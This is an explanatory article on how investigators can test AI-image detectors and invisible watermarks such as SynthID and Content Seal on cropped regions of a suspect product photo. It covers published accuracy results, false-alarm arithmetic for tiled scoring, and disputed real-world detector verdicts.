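A whole-image detector scores whatever pixels it receives, so an investigator can use it to compare parts of a picture. If the bottle alone scores low and the counter alone scores high, the two may have different histories. This works even with a commercial detector whose design is secret. But a crop has new edges, fewer pixels and less context than the full picture, and each of these differences can change the score.

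### The procedure

The investigator should start from the largest and least processed copy of the file she can get. For the seller's picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the steps are:

1. Choose the regions before running the detector. Trace the bottle's outline, then move it a few pixels inward for the bottle test and outward for the counter test, to keep mixed border pixels out of both.
2. Score the full picture.
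3. Score the bottle alone, first as a rectangle cut from inside it, then as the whole outline with everything else filled in.
4. Score the counter alone, first as rectangles that contain no bottle, then with the bottle covered.
5. Cut the picture into overlapping square tiles and score each one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the crop edges shifted and with different fills, such as grey, white, the picture's average colour and a heavy blur.
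7. Do exactly the same with pictures of known origin, both unedited photos of similar bottles and similar pictures that a model generated.

A high score for one region is worth pursuing if it remains high after the changes in step 6 and rarely occurs in the real photos in step 7. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure on product photographs, but researchers have tested most of the steps separately.

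The tiles should overlap because a small edit can lie across a border. Suppose the repaired scratch is 100 pixels square and the tiles are 125 pixels square. If the tiles only touch, the grid can split the scratch equally between four of them, so that each contains only a quarter of it. If each tile overlaps the next by half, one tile always contains at least about two thirds of the scratch.

### Scoring the edited region and the background separately

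In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu and colleagues gave detectors only the edited region of each picture, and then only the background. They tested both standard inpainting, where the decoder redraws the whole picture, and the same edits with the original background restored. The table shows the share of real and edited pictures each detector classified correctly.

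| Detector | Standard: whole picture | Standard: edited region | Standard: background | Restored: whole picture | Restored: edited region | Restored: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 74.7% | 94.9% | 55.4% | 75.3% | 56.1% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 65.0% | 89.1% | 55.5% | 65.0% | 53.0% |
| Hive | 91.4% | 60.0% | 86.6% | 54.8% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| CLIP 10+ | 65.8% | 87.5% | 68.7% | 56.3% | 87.4% | 61.5% |
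| SPAI | 66.1% | 43.2% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 43.4% | 43.3% |

On standard inpainting, Corvi2023 did as well with the background alone as with the whole picture, even though the edit wasn't meant to change the background. It did much worse with the edited region alone. An investigator who ran these two tests on a single picture could easily conclude that the background was fake and the new object real. Sightengine and Hive showed the same pattern, and their results on the edited region were not far above chance.

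The results for restored backgrounds are the best evidence for cropping. Corvi2023 correctly classified 55.4% of the whole pictures but 75.3% of the edited regions. CLIP 10+, a small classifier built on CLIP, improved from 56.3% to 87.4%. The original pixels around a spliced edit apparently obscure the evidence inside it. However, the researchers knew where each edit was, while an investigator often has to try many regions, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. SPAI did worse than guessing on the edited regions, so cropping doesn't suit every detector.

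The last column roughly shows how much masking itself can disturb a score. A restored background consists of the same pixels as the background of the real photo, so accuracy should be 50%, but it ranged from 43.3% to 61.5%. The fill, or a few edited pixels along the border, may explain the difference, but the study doesn't report what filled the hidden areas. A gap of a few points between two masked inputs therefore means little.

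Nebioglu and colleagues also trained an EfficientNet network only on crops of edited regions. It classified 88.7% of such crops correctly, so the regions contain usable evidence, although that evidence could be the decoder's trace as much as the invented content. On whole pictures from standard inpainting, it scored 70.7%, while a network trained on whole pictures scored 95.2%. The researchers take this gap as a measure of how much ordinary training relies on the background trace. Part of the gap may exist because the first network had never been trained on whole pictures. But with the original background restored, the two networks were about equal, at 59.5% and 56.7%, which supports the researchers' reading.

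### Why the unedited part can look generated

In a full regeneration, the decoder also redraws the unedited background. Nebioglu and colleagues found that 43% of the total change in pixel values after standard inpainting was outside the edited region.

The trace also tends to be stronger where the photo had more fine detail to lose. B-Free was more likely to flag a standard inpainting when the original background contained more fine detail (a rank correlation of 0.44). If the seller repairs the cap and saves the full regeneration, a grainy stone counter may therefore score higher than the repaired cap, which is smooth.

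Fully generated pictures can also give results that vary across the image. *PGC* (2026) used SHAP, a method that divides a network's score among the parts of its input, on images from seven generators. Most of the evidence for "fake" came from the background, and on balance the foreground counted slightly against that verdict. In version A, a low score for the bottle alone would therefore be poor evidence that the bottle was photographed.

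The closest published match to version C is the set of 25,624 images that Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) describe in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*. They kept the main subject of each photo and replaced or edited the background. For every kind of edit they also made a control, an authentic picture that went through the same processing but gained no new content. The control for generated backgrounds was a photo whose background had been through an autoencoder while its subject kept the original pixels.

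B-Free flagged 94% of these controls, compared with 35% of the untouched photos. The 35% is unusually high because the researchers set the threshold to suit a collection in which most pictures were edited. B-Free separated photos with new backgrounds generated by Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 2.2 or FLUX.1 Fill from untouched photos with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00. The AUC fell to between 0.77 and 0.88 when the comparison was with photos whose backgrounds had only been through the same model's autoencoder.

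For small background edits, the AUC against such controls was 0.113, meaning that B-Free gave the higher score to the photo without new content in about 89% of comparisons. A high score for the counter and a low one for the bottle is therefore good evidence that a model's decoder produced the counter's pixels, but much weaker evidence that the counter never existed. The localisers that Uluirmak and Kurban tested without further training tended to make the opposite mistake and mark the preserved subject.

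### How small a crop can be

A smaller crop gives a detector less information, but a detector trained on small crops may lose little accuracy. *Localization of Synthetic Manipulations in Western Blot Images* (2024) compared patch sizes on Western blots, a common type of laboratory image. The best accuracy fell from 99.8% with patches 128 pixels wide to 96.5% with patches 32 pixels wide.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Closer* that generated faces could be identified almost as accurately from one randomly placed patch of 64 by 64 pixels (98.8%) as from the whole picture of 256 by 256 pixels (99.0%). On a more varied collection, a detector trained on patches reached 87.3% with one patch per picture, 91.8% with four and 93.0% with 64. More patches brought no further gain. *TextureCrop* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with one crop noticeably worse than five and little difference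 between five and ten.

Detectors would probably do worse than this on the seller's picture. Zhang and colleagues warn that they chose some of their trained detectors using the test data, which inflates results. They also gave every patch the label of the picture it came from, which is correct for version A but wrong for version C, and they say their results do not cover mixed pictures. A commercial detector trained on whole pictures may do much worse on a patch of 64 pixels.

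A few crops may be enough to decide whether a model generated a whole picture, but finding a repaired scratch requires tiling the entire frame. Small tiles locate a trace more precisely, while large ones usually give more reliable scores, so running two sizes, such as 128 and 256 pixels, is a reasonable compromise.

### What the software does before it computes a score

Detectors usually work on inputs of a fixed size, and the software often crops or resizes a picture without notifying the user. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its settings for ten detectors. Four cut a single square from the centre, five resize the picture, and B-Free takes five large crops.

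DDA uses only the central 336 by 336 pixels, or 11% of the seller's picture. If her bottle is centered and measures 320 pixels wide by 625 pixels tall, it fills 95% of that square. In version C, DDA's score for the "whole" picture would depend almost entirely on the photographed bottle, although a model generated 80% of the pixels. The investigator needs to know the input size before she can interpret any of the scores.

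Resizing makes crops hard to compare with the full picture. PE-518, another of the ten, resizes every input to 518 by 518 pixels. It shrinks the seller's picture to about half its width but enlarges a 125-pixel tile about fourfold, so the same trace reaches the network at two very different scales.

Resizing can also weaken the trace, so *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) recommends cropping instead. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) compared the two on six detectors and found that cropping generally worked better, mainly because the detectors wrongly flagged fewer real photos.

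Results from Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. PE-336 has the same design as PE-518 but shrinks pictures further. It wrongly flagged 8.6% of real photos, compared with 1.7% for PE-518, while the two detected similar shares of AI images (20.5% and 22.8%, respectively).

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) reports that human and AI-generated paintings form largely separate groups in CLIP's numerical description of them, even when the images are heavily shrunk. It's unclear whether this also holds for product photographs.

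If possible, the investigator should choose a detector whose input fits inside the region she wants to test. A 224-pixel square crop fits inside the 320-pixel-wide bottle without resizing or fill, but DDA's 336-pixel square is too wide.

### Edges, flat areas and lost context

Covering part of a picture with grey creates a sharp outline that no camera or model produced, and a detector may respond to that outline. Changing the fill helps reveal whether it does. Yu and colleagues tried a gentler method on 126 AI images that had appeared in online posts, surrounded by captions and buttons. They blurred everything outside the image and left the image at its original size. PE-518 detected 13 of the 126 in the full posts, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping. The two extra detections after cropping may come from the change of scale, because the image content was the same.

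DDA detected 43 images with blurred surroundings and 43 after cropping, but its verdict differed between the two versions for 16 images, eight in each direction. The framing alone changed the result for about one image in eight. An investigator with a single picture can't average out such changes, so she should repeat each test with several crops and fills.

A detector's result on a single crop can be confusing. According to GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS tested online detectors in February 2024 on a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. The tools identified the full picture as AI-generated, but a detector classified the right-hand side as real after the testers cropped and rescaled it. Cropping and rescaling changed the content, size and sharpness at once, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

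Flat areas are a particular problem for product photography. *FerretNet* (2025) describes a generated image of a giraffe that its detector missed, largely because a smooth sky filled much of the frame. Copyleaks, which sells a detector that maps altered pixels, also warns that very uniform areas give its software a weak signal.

In the face experiment by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was 98.7% with the plainest patches and 94.9% with the most detailed. Konstantinidou and colleagues found that detailed crops worked better than central ones for two detectors but worse for a third. The best kind of crop seems to depend on the detector and its training. An overexposed, pure white background carries no trace, so a low score there is uninformative, though a slightly noisy grey wall may still carry one.

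Cropping also removes context, which matters most for general-purpose AI models that can read text and recognise events. In tests by Yu and colleagues, cropping raised the average detection rate of conventional detectors by 5.0 percentage points but lowered the average for eight general-purpose models by 12.8 points. The general-purpose models' rate fell by 44.8 points on 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and text about the claim. It hardly changed on 35 posts where the crop removed neither.

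A chatbot that flags the seller's full picture but not the cropped bottle may therefore have relied on a caption in the corner. Cropping also removes some physical evidence. For example, a viewer can tell that a shadow is missing only if the crop includes both the bottle and the counter.

Finally, saving a crop as a JPEG compresses it again. In tests by Nebioglu and colleagues, JPEG compression at quality 80 lowered Corvi2023's detection rate on standard inpainting from 89% to 61%. The new file's compression blocks also start at the corner of the crop, so they usually don't line up with the old ones. Saving crops in a lossless format such as PNG avoids both problems, unless the detection service compresses uploads itself.

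### Choosing the control pictures

*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) shows why the controls need the same treatment as the suspect picture. It tested a measure of how far a picture differs from its original. The measure perfectly separated AI-altered pictures from control photos that had only been lightly compressed or slightly shrunk. The paper then added harsher controls, including 25 photos cropped to their centres. The measure flagged all 25 as redrawn by AI because cropping had moved their content, and their average score was higher than that of typical output from OpenAI's gpt-image-1.

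File formats can mislead in the same way. In the first version of their collection, Uluirmak and Kurban stored authentic photos without compression and all the controls as JPEG files. A simple classifier using only file properties flagged 30% of the authentic photos and 100% of the controls. Much of the apparent sensitivity to processing came from this difference in format. In the new version, all pictures derived from one photo share the same format and quality.

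For the seller's picture, good real controls are unedited photos of similar bottles, downloaded from the same marketplace so that they have had the same resizing and compression. The generated controls should include pictures from several models. Real product photos that have been encoded and decoded by an autoencoder are just as useful as controls. If the detector flags those as often as it flags generated pictures, its scores can show where pixels came from a decoder but not where a model invented something.

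Comparing the suspect picture with its original, if the investigator has found it, is not a reliable substitute for the controls. Yu and colleagues compared 20 documented edits with their originals. B-Free scored the edit higher in 13 of the 20 pairs, when chance alone would give about ten, and it classified both pictures correctly in only four.

### How many false alarms 64 tiles produce

Some newer detectors have tiling built in. The detector in *Attention to Detail* (2026) combines a shrunken copy of the whole picture with full-resolution crops of 224 by 224 pixels. *Learning to Falsify* (2026) divides the picture into tiles, and each tile into small patches, to find local flaws that count as evidence against the whole image being real.

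How a program combines tile scores determines what it can find. Suppose 63 tiles score 0.05 and the one with the repaired scratch scores 0.95. The average is 0.06, so a detector that averages its tiles, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, would not flag the picture. A detector that used the highest score would flag it, but it would also flag an unaltered picture if a single tile wrongly scored high.

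If each tile of a real photo has a probability p of a false alarm, and the m tiles are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With 64 tiles and a false-positive rate of 1% per tile, 47% of real photos (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) would have at least one tile flagged as AI-generated. Many detectors have false-positive rates above 1%. B-Free, run on whole images, flagged 3.1% of the real photos in the test by Yu and colleagues. At that rate per tile, 87% of real photos would have at least one false alarm.

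Tiles from the same photo are not independent, even if they don't overlap. They share a camera, lighting, retouching and compression, so false alarms tend to cluster in a few difficult photos. If all 64 tiles of a photo were always right or wrong together, the chance of a false alarm would drop back to 1%. The 47% therefore shows how large the problem can be, but it doesn't predict the false alarm rate of a particular detector.

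Overlapping the tiles increases their number more than it increases the evidence. With tiles 125 pixels wide that overlap by half, the seller's picture has 15 rows of 15, or 225 tiles. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%. The true chance is lower because neighbouring tiles share half their pixels, but it is at least as high as for the 64 tiles that only touch, since the 225 include those. The expected number of false alarms from 225 tiles is 2.25 per photo whether or not the tiles are independent, but with overlap the false alarms tend to cluster. Most points in the picture lie in four tiles, so four adjacent flags may all come from one odd reflection on the glass and shouldn't count as four findings.

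The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, each of the 64 tiles may have a false-positive rate of only 0.016%, or 1 in 6,400. This works even if the tiles depend on each other, but finding the right threshold would take tens of thousands of tiles from real photos, and a threshold that strict would miss many real edits. With 225 overlapping tiles, the threshold becomes stricter still, although the added tiles contain little that hasn't already been tested.

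Holm's method is slightly less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest, compares the strongest with the permitted rate divided by 64, the next with the rate divided by 63, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Uluirmak and Kurban used it to check whether a training method had improved their detectors. Three of 12 comparisons were significant before the correction, and two were after it.

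A better way to handle overlapping tiles is to calibrate the whole procedure at once. The investigator runs every tile, crop and fill on a set of real control photos and records only the highest score from each photo. If she has 1,000 controls, she sets the threshold so that ten of these scores exceed it. A new real photo of the same kind then has about a 1% chance of producing any false alarm, however much the tiles overlap.

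With fewer controls, she can still rank the suspect picture among them. If its highest score is higher than those of all 199 controls, a comparable real photo would have a 1 in 200 chance of doing the same. The calculation covers only the tests she also ran on the controls. If she tries a new crop because the first results were disappointing, she has to run that crop on the controls too.

### What the five bottle pictures would show

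With an ideal detector of generator traces, scoring the bottle and the counter separately could give four results.

| Bottle alone | Counter alone | Version | Other histories with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Trace | A, B and E | A photo with a repaired scratch, saved as a full regeneration |
| No trace | Trace | C | A real photo in which only the background went through an AI enhancer |
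| Trace | No trace | None of the five | A generated bottle pasted onto a photographed counter, or a real bottle that someone enhanced before pasting it |
| No trace | No trace | D | An untouched photo, or a conventional 3D render |

The full-image score would be least helpful for version C because it combines two parts with different origins. Scoring each part separately resolves that case and is most useful there.

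A model produced every pixel in A, B and E, so more tiles, better controls or even a perfect detector wouldn't separate them. They differ only in the model's input, which was a text prompt for A, a photo of the real bottle for B, and a finished composite of two photographs for E. To tell them apart, the investigator needs evidence of that input, such as the seller's reference photo or the composite from before the enhancement.

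## Invisible watermarks on crops, small edits and composites

An invisible watermark is a signal that a model's provider adds on purpose so that it can recognise the output later, unlike the generator traces that image models leave as a by-product of computing pixels. Because the provider knows which pattern to look for, its detector can raise far fewer false alarms than the trained detectors that investigators run on crops. But a watermark shows only that a picture, or some part of it, went through one provider's software, and in a composite it's often unclear which part.

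### How SynthID marks a picture

Google's watermark, SynthID, is the best documented system in wide use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built it. By then, Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames.

After the image model finishes the picture, a marking network slightly changes the pixel values, and a reading network can later look for that change. The paper calls these two networks the encoder and decoder, but they are separate from the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model. The reading network needs only the suspect file, not the unmarked original or the prompt.

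Let f(x) be the marked version of a picture x, and let g be the reading network's answer, +1 for marked and −1 for unmarked. Training looks for the f and g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, τ is a random everyday change such as cropping or compression, and d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. Raising it would make the mark easier to find after editing, but also easier to see.

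The mark also carries a payload, a string of bits that can identify the model or company that produced the picture. In SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, the payload is 136 bits. A provider could in principle use some of these bits to record whether the model worked from text or from a photo, which would distinguish version A of the seller's picture from version B, but Gowal and colleagues don't describe such a use.

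Because the watermark is added after generation, it may not follow the border between generated and photographed pixels. Suppose an editing tool repairs the scratch on the cap, splices the repair into the photo and then marks the finished file. The mark covers the whole picture, although 99% of the pixels came from a camera. If the tool marks the model's output before splicing, only the repaired 1% carries the mark. An investigator usually can't tell which order a tool uses, so even a perfect map of the mark wouldn't reliably show which pixels were generated.

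Some pictures are hard to watermark without visible damage. Gowal and colleagues mention logos with a few uniform colours, slow gradients and black-and-white images, and they note that a provider can choose to leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked. Catalogue pictures may be among the harder cases, because a plain white background behind a bottle makes most of the image uniform.

### The threshold, and pictures that fit neither group

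The reading network gives each picture a score, and a picture that scores above a threshold counts as watermarked. After training, the engineers run the network on pictures known to be unmarked and set the threshold so that only a small share of them exceed it. In the published tests this false-positive rate was 0.1%, compared with 3.1% for B-Free in the test by Yu and colleagues.

Gowal and colleagues reject the AUC as a measure because most of it depends on false-positive rates that no provider would accept. They also insist on a single threshold for all kinds of editing. Some earlier studies chose a separate threshold for each kind, which overstated how robust their watermarks were, because in real use nobody can tell the detector how a file was edited.

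For real use, the paper proposes comparing the score with those of n unmarked and n marked example pictures:

p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

p₁ = (1 + number of marked examples that score no higher) / (n + 1)

A small p₀ means the picture would be unusual among unmarked pictures, and a small p₁ means it would be unusual among marked ones. If the service reports a mark only when p₀ is at most 0.001, its false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, as long as the examples resemble the pictures people upload.

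With 9,999 examples in each group, a fully marked picture might score higher than every unmarked example, for a p₀ of 0.0001, and in the middle of the marked ones. Version C, with its photographed bottle on a generated counter, could score between the groups. If four unmarked examples score at least as high as Version C and two marked examples score no higher, p₀ is 0.0005 and p₁ is 0.0003, so the picture fits neither group.

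Gowal and colleagues control both kinds of error by letting the service give no verdict on some pictures. A partly marked composite is a natural candidate, but they don't discuss composites when they describe this option. A service that used only p₀ would report a mark in this example.

The service can also abstain when heavy editing leaves several different payloads that fit the damaged bits about equally well. The number of payloads that fit is often a good sign of whether someone has tampered with the file.

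### What Google tested, and what it left for later

The researchers tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photos with 30 common changes, including compression, colour filters, rotation and added text. They applied each change both at a random strength and at its most severe. The table shows the share of watermarked photos that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. WAM is a research system from Meta.

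| Kind of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | WAM, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlays | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Spatial changes | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several changes in a row | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

These results are excellent, but they are limited as evidence about composites. The paper gives no separate figure for cropping, which is presumably included in the spatial changes, so the 99.97% doesn't show how small a crop can be and still be detected. The third row refers to several edits of one picture, not to several pictures joined together. Google also ran the tests itself, on the partner variant, so its public service may perform differently.

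The overlays come closest to version C, the marked counter with a photographed bottle pasted onto it. They include text and logos placed on top of a marked picture, and the detector found the watermark in all of them. That is encouraging for version C, but the bottle covers a fifth of the frame and a logo usually covers less.

The tests don't cover the opposite case, a marked bottle pasted onto an unmarked photo. Gowal and colleagues list "fractional watermarks", where only part of a file carries a mark, as future work. WAM can already mark separate areas of a picture and map the marked areas it finds, but the researchers used it to mark whole pictures in their comparison.

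### Which pictures carry SynthID, and what the detector returns

Google announced a detector website in May 2025, limited it at first to selected testers, and opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026. Bell (2026), in *Google's AI detection website is now available*, reports that it flags content from OpenAI, Google, Apple and other companies. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, but not Apple. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple as a SynthID partner, along with ElevenLabs, which makes AI audio tools. According to EBU Spotlight, a verification site run by the European Broadcasting Union, OpenAI's marked output includes pictures made in ChatGPT, in the company's coding tool Codex and through its programming interface.

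A company's pictures may lack SynthID even if the company has partnered with Google. Google and OpenAI announced their cooperation in May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. When Gowal and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, OpenAI had promised an invisible watermark for images but not released one. A product picture made with ChatGPT in early 2025 will therefore probably test negative for SynthID. So will pictures from Meta, which uses its own watermark, and from many open models that sellers can run on their own computers.

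GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reports that the detector's website returns "SynthID was detected: This media was made with Google AI" for a video made with Google's tools. If it gave the same answer for a seller's photo of a real bottle placed on a generated counter, the seller could fairly object to the word "made", because only the counter was generated.

People can also check a picture by uploading it to Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to the service's more carefully worded help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a positive result means Google's models created or edited "all or part" of the image. For a video, Gemini names the portions where it found a mark, but the page mentions no such breakdown for still pictures.

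The two services can also disagree for a harmless reason. According to the help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, even though other companies have adopted SynthID. Gemini could therefore fail to flag a ChatGPT picture that the website flags.

### Reading an answer for the bottle pictures

The table assumes that the seller used a model whose provider marks its output. The entries are inferences from how marking works.

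| Picture | Pixels that carry the mark | What a positive answer would tell a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A: generated from text | All | A model produced the picture |
| B: re-rendered from a photo | All | A model produced the pixels, but the bottle exists |
| C: photographed bottle, generated counter | Counter only (80%) | The answer is right about the counter and wrong about the bottle |
| D: photographed bottle, photographed counter | None | The answer is a false alarm |
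| E: version D after a generative enhancer | All, if the enhancer's provider adds marks | A model redrew a scene made from photographs |
| Generated bottle pasted onto a photographed counter | Bottle only (20%) | The product itself may be invented |
| Scratch repaired by a model | All, about 1% or none, depending on the tool | Very little about the size or place of the edit |

A positive result is most likely to mislead in Version B, because the watermark can cover an entire picture that accurately shows a real product. A generated bottle pasted onto a photographed counter is more worrying for a buyer, but it is harder to detect because only a fragment of the watermark remains.

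Small edits may leave no detectable watermark. Google's help page lists "Likely too small an edit" and "Not enough details to watermark" among the reasons for an unclear result. A repaired scratch or a changed digit on the label could easily be too small.

The same page overstates what a negative result shows. It says that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google AI didn't create or edit the picture. That can't be right in general, because the page also warns about small edits and says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. It is safer to conclude only that the service found no mark it could recognise. A negative result also gives no information about whether the picture came from a generator that adds no mark, or one that adds a mark the service can't read.

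Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that people can deliberately remove or forge watermarks. *MetaSeal*, a 2026 paper on image attribution, also warns that current watermarks remain vulnerable to forgery.

### Reuters' cropping test of Meta's Content Seal

Meta launched an image model, Muse Image, and a preview of a detection tool in July 2026. Every picture from the model carries an invisible watermark called Content Seal, and Meta said on its website that the tool could identify these pictures even after cropping.

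In an analysis that GDN Online republished, Reuters tested this claim on 40 pictures its journalists had generated with Muse Image. The tool verified all 40. After the journalists cropped them to about a third to a half of their original size, the tool failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

With only 40 pictures, the true rate could be quite different. The 95% Wilson interval for 22 out of 40 runs from about 40% to 69%. Even the perfect score on the originals is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 91%. These intervals account only for chance variation, not for the choice of subjects or how the journalists placed their crops.

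Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive ordinary editing, although the signal "may be lost if an image is heavily cropped" (quoted in The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*). The article calls the pictures "lightly edited" and compares the crop to what anyone does before posting. That seems unfair to Meta, since most people crop out less than the half to two thirds removed here. Heavy cropping is routine in composites, though. For example, a seller who cuts a generated bottle out of its background discards most of the watermarked picture.

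Other watermarks have had similar trouble. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, several rivals to SynthID-O detected fewer than half of the marked pictures after the most severe spatial changes, and the worst detected about 15%. SynthID-O did far better in those tests than Content Seal did in the Reuters test, but the results aren't comparable because the pictures, edits and testers were all different.

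Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none. That is true for a marketplace that screens millions of pictures, where every mark found helps even if many are missed. It helps an investigator with one disputed picture much less, because if she finds no mark, she can't tell whether the picture is one of the misses.

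### Can a watermark be located crop by crop?

Reuters' result shows why testing the bottle and the counter separately is unlikely to be a good way to find which of them carries Content Seal. The method would work if Content Seal behaved like an ideal trace.

Start with a single crop. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the bottle carries the mark, and the tool finds nothing in the crop. If it misses 55% of marked crops and almost never flags unmarked ones, the chance that the bottle is marked falls to

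0.5 × 0.55 / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35

Over the interval from 40% to 69%, the answer ranges from 29% to 41%. The negative result changes her estimate a little, but not nearly enough for her to call the bottle a photograph.

Comparing two crops can be even more misleading. In version B the mark covers everything, but the tool has only a 45% chance of detecting it in each crop. If the misses are independent, the tool will flag one crop and pass the other in about half of such pictures (2 × 0.45 × 0.55). In about a quarter of all version B pictures, it will flag the counter and pass the bottle, which is the pattern she would expect from version C.

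These figures apply to crops of a third to a half of the picture. The bottle fills 20% of the seller's frame, and a tile of 125 by 125 pixels covers 1.6%. If Reuters measured size by area, both are smaller than anything it tested, and the miss rate would probably be higher. The watermark may be even harder to detect in a bottle pasted into another picture, because the seller has usually resized the bottle and unmarked pixels surround it.

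Positive results on crops are much more useful. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, testing 64 independent tiles would produce at least one false alarm in about 6% of unmarked pictures, compared with 47% at a rate of 1%. A mark in several separate tiles would therefore be strong evidence that those pixels went through the provider's software. But providers set their thresholds with their own example pictures, and nobody seems to have published the rate for small tiles. If the tool marked the whole file after splicing in an edit, the flagged tiles may also contain untouched camera pixels.

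Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours, so checking 64 tiles would take about a week. Google advises users to crop screenshots tightly around the image and not to upload a collage of several distinct pictures. A manual composite is in effect a collage with hidden seams, so Gemini's answers may be less reliable for composites.

The investigator can still run a modest control test by generating several similar pictures with the same provider's model, cropping them exactly as she cropped the suspect picture, and counting how many the tool detects. If it detects nearly all of them, a negative result on the suspect crop is some evidence that the crop has no watermark. If it misses half, she should rely on the full picture and count only positive results from the crops.

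### The White House arrest photo

On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The Intercept (2026) used a SynthID check in Gemini and reported that someone had altered the photo with Google's AI tools. It later added that further checks gave inconsistent results.

The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) explains that the journalists had uploaded three files to Gemini: the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and a calmer version that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted less than an hour earlier. According to Gemini's response, SynthID indicated that Google AI had likely generated or modified all or part of the first two. The response described Noem's version as apparently the original.

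After publication, Google told the journalists it couldn't reproduce the result. When they asked Gemini again, it called the White House picture an authentic photograph. This time it didn't mention SynthID, and it described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's version but not the White House's. In a third check, less than an hour later, Gemini mentioned SynthID and said the picture "was not made with Google AI".

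Only the first and third replies include a SynthID result, and the two results contradict each other. Either the first was a false positive or the third missed a real watermark. Google never explained the discrepancy, and outsiders couldn't determine which result was wrong because at that time there was no easy way to look for the watermark without Google's tool.

The chatbot is a plausible source of error. It passes on the detector's result in its own words, so it can attach a result to the wrong file or give an answer without running the check. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes Gemini mixing up SynthID results within one chat and producing both false positives and false negatives. Such a mix-up could explain the second reply in particular. If none of the three files carried a mark, none should have produced a positive, so a mix-up doesn't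 easily explain the first reply unless Gemini reported a result the detector never returned.

There was little doubt that the picture had been altered. Noem's version shows the same scene without tears, a lawyer who was present said that Levy Armstrong was calm, and the White House didn't dispute the alteration. The watermark check was meant to show which company's tool made the change, but it didn't. Finding the source photo for a product picture can also establish an alteration that a watermark check leaves uncertain.

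The episode also suggests that investigators should check one file per chat, prefer the dedicated website, and save the exact question and answer. The Intercept hadn't kept the wording of its first prompt, which Google repeatedly asked for. A single confusing case doesn't show that SynthID itself is unreliable, and The Intercept also mentions that the tool exposed a fake arrest photo of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

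### Five apparently real pictures

A dedicated detector's results can be disputed too. Two weeks after Google opened its detector website to the public, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the images weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

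The update suggests that at least some of these results needed correcting, but the denials alone don't prove that all five were false alarms. A politician may not know that a staff member used an AI tool in a phone's photo app to remove a passer-by, and "made or edited" would then be true of a real photograph. The label covers both invented scenes and retouched ones, so readers could take an accurate result as an accusation of fakery.

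Five cases can't show how often the tool is wrong either, because calculating that rate also requires knowing how many unmarked pictures people checked. Even at the 0.1% false alarm rate that Gowal and colleagues used in their tests, a million unmarked uploads would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Once anyone can use a detector, some of its false alarms will involve well-known people.

A weaker report bears more directly on product photography. Berg (2026), a photojournalist, told Google in February that SynthID flagged his authentic photographs as generated with Google AI after he had edited them with masking tools in Adobe Lightroom Classic. Product photographers routinely use such tools. This is one person's unconfirmed account, so it justifies little more than testing a few conventionally edited photos as controls.

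Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can change the network that reads its watermarks at any time, while the marks already in circulation don't change. With this update, the same product picture may get one answer in early October and another in November, so an investigator should record the date of each check.

### The law on public detectors

New duties took effect on 2 August 2026 under the California AI Transparency Act and the EU's AI Act. According to Indicator's summary, both laws require AI providers to offer a public tool that shows whether their systems made or edited a piece of content.

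California's law applies to generative AI providers that are accessible in the state and have at least a million users. The EU requires all providers to mark their output, but Indicator notes that only the 82 companies that signed the relevant section of the EU's code of practice have agreed to build a detector. Google is one of them, according to Massin.

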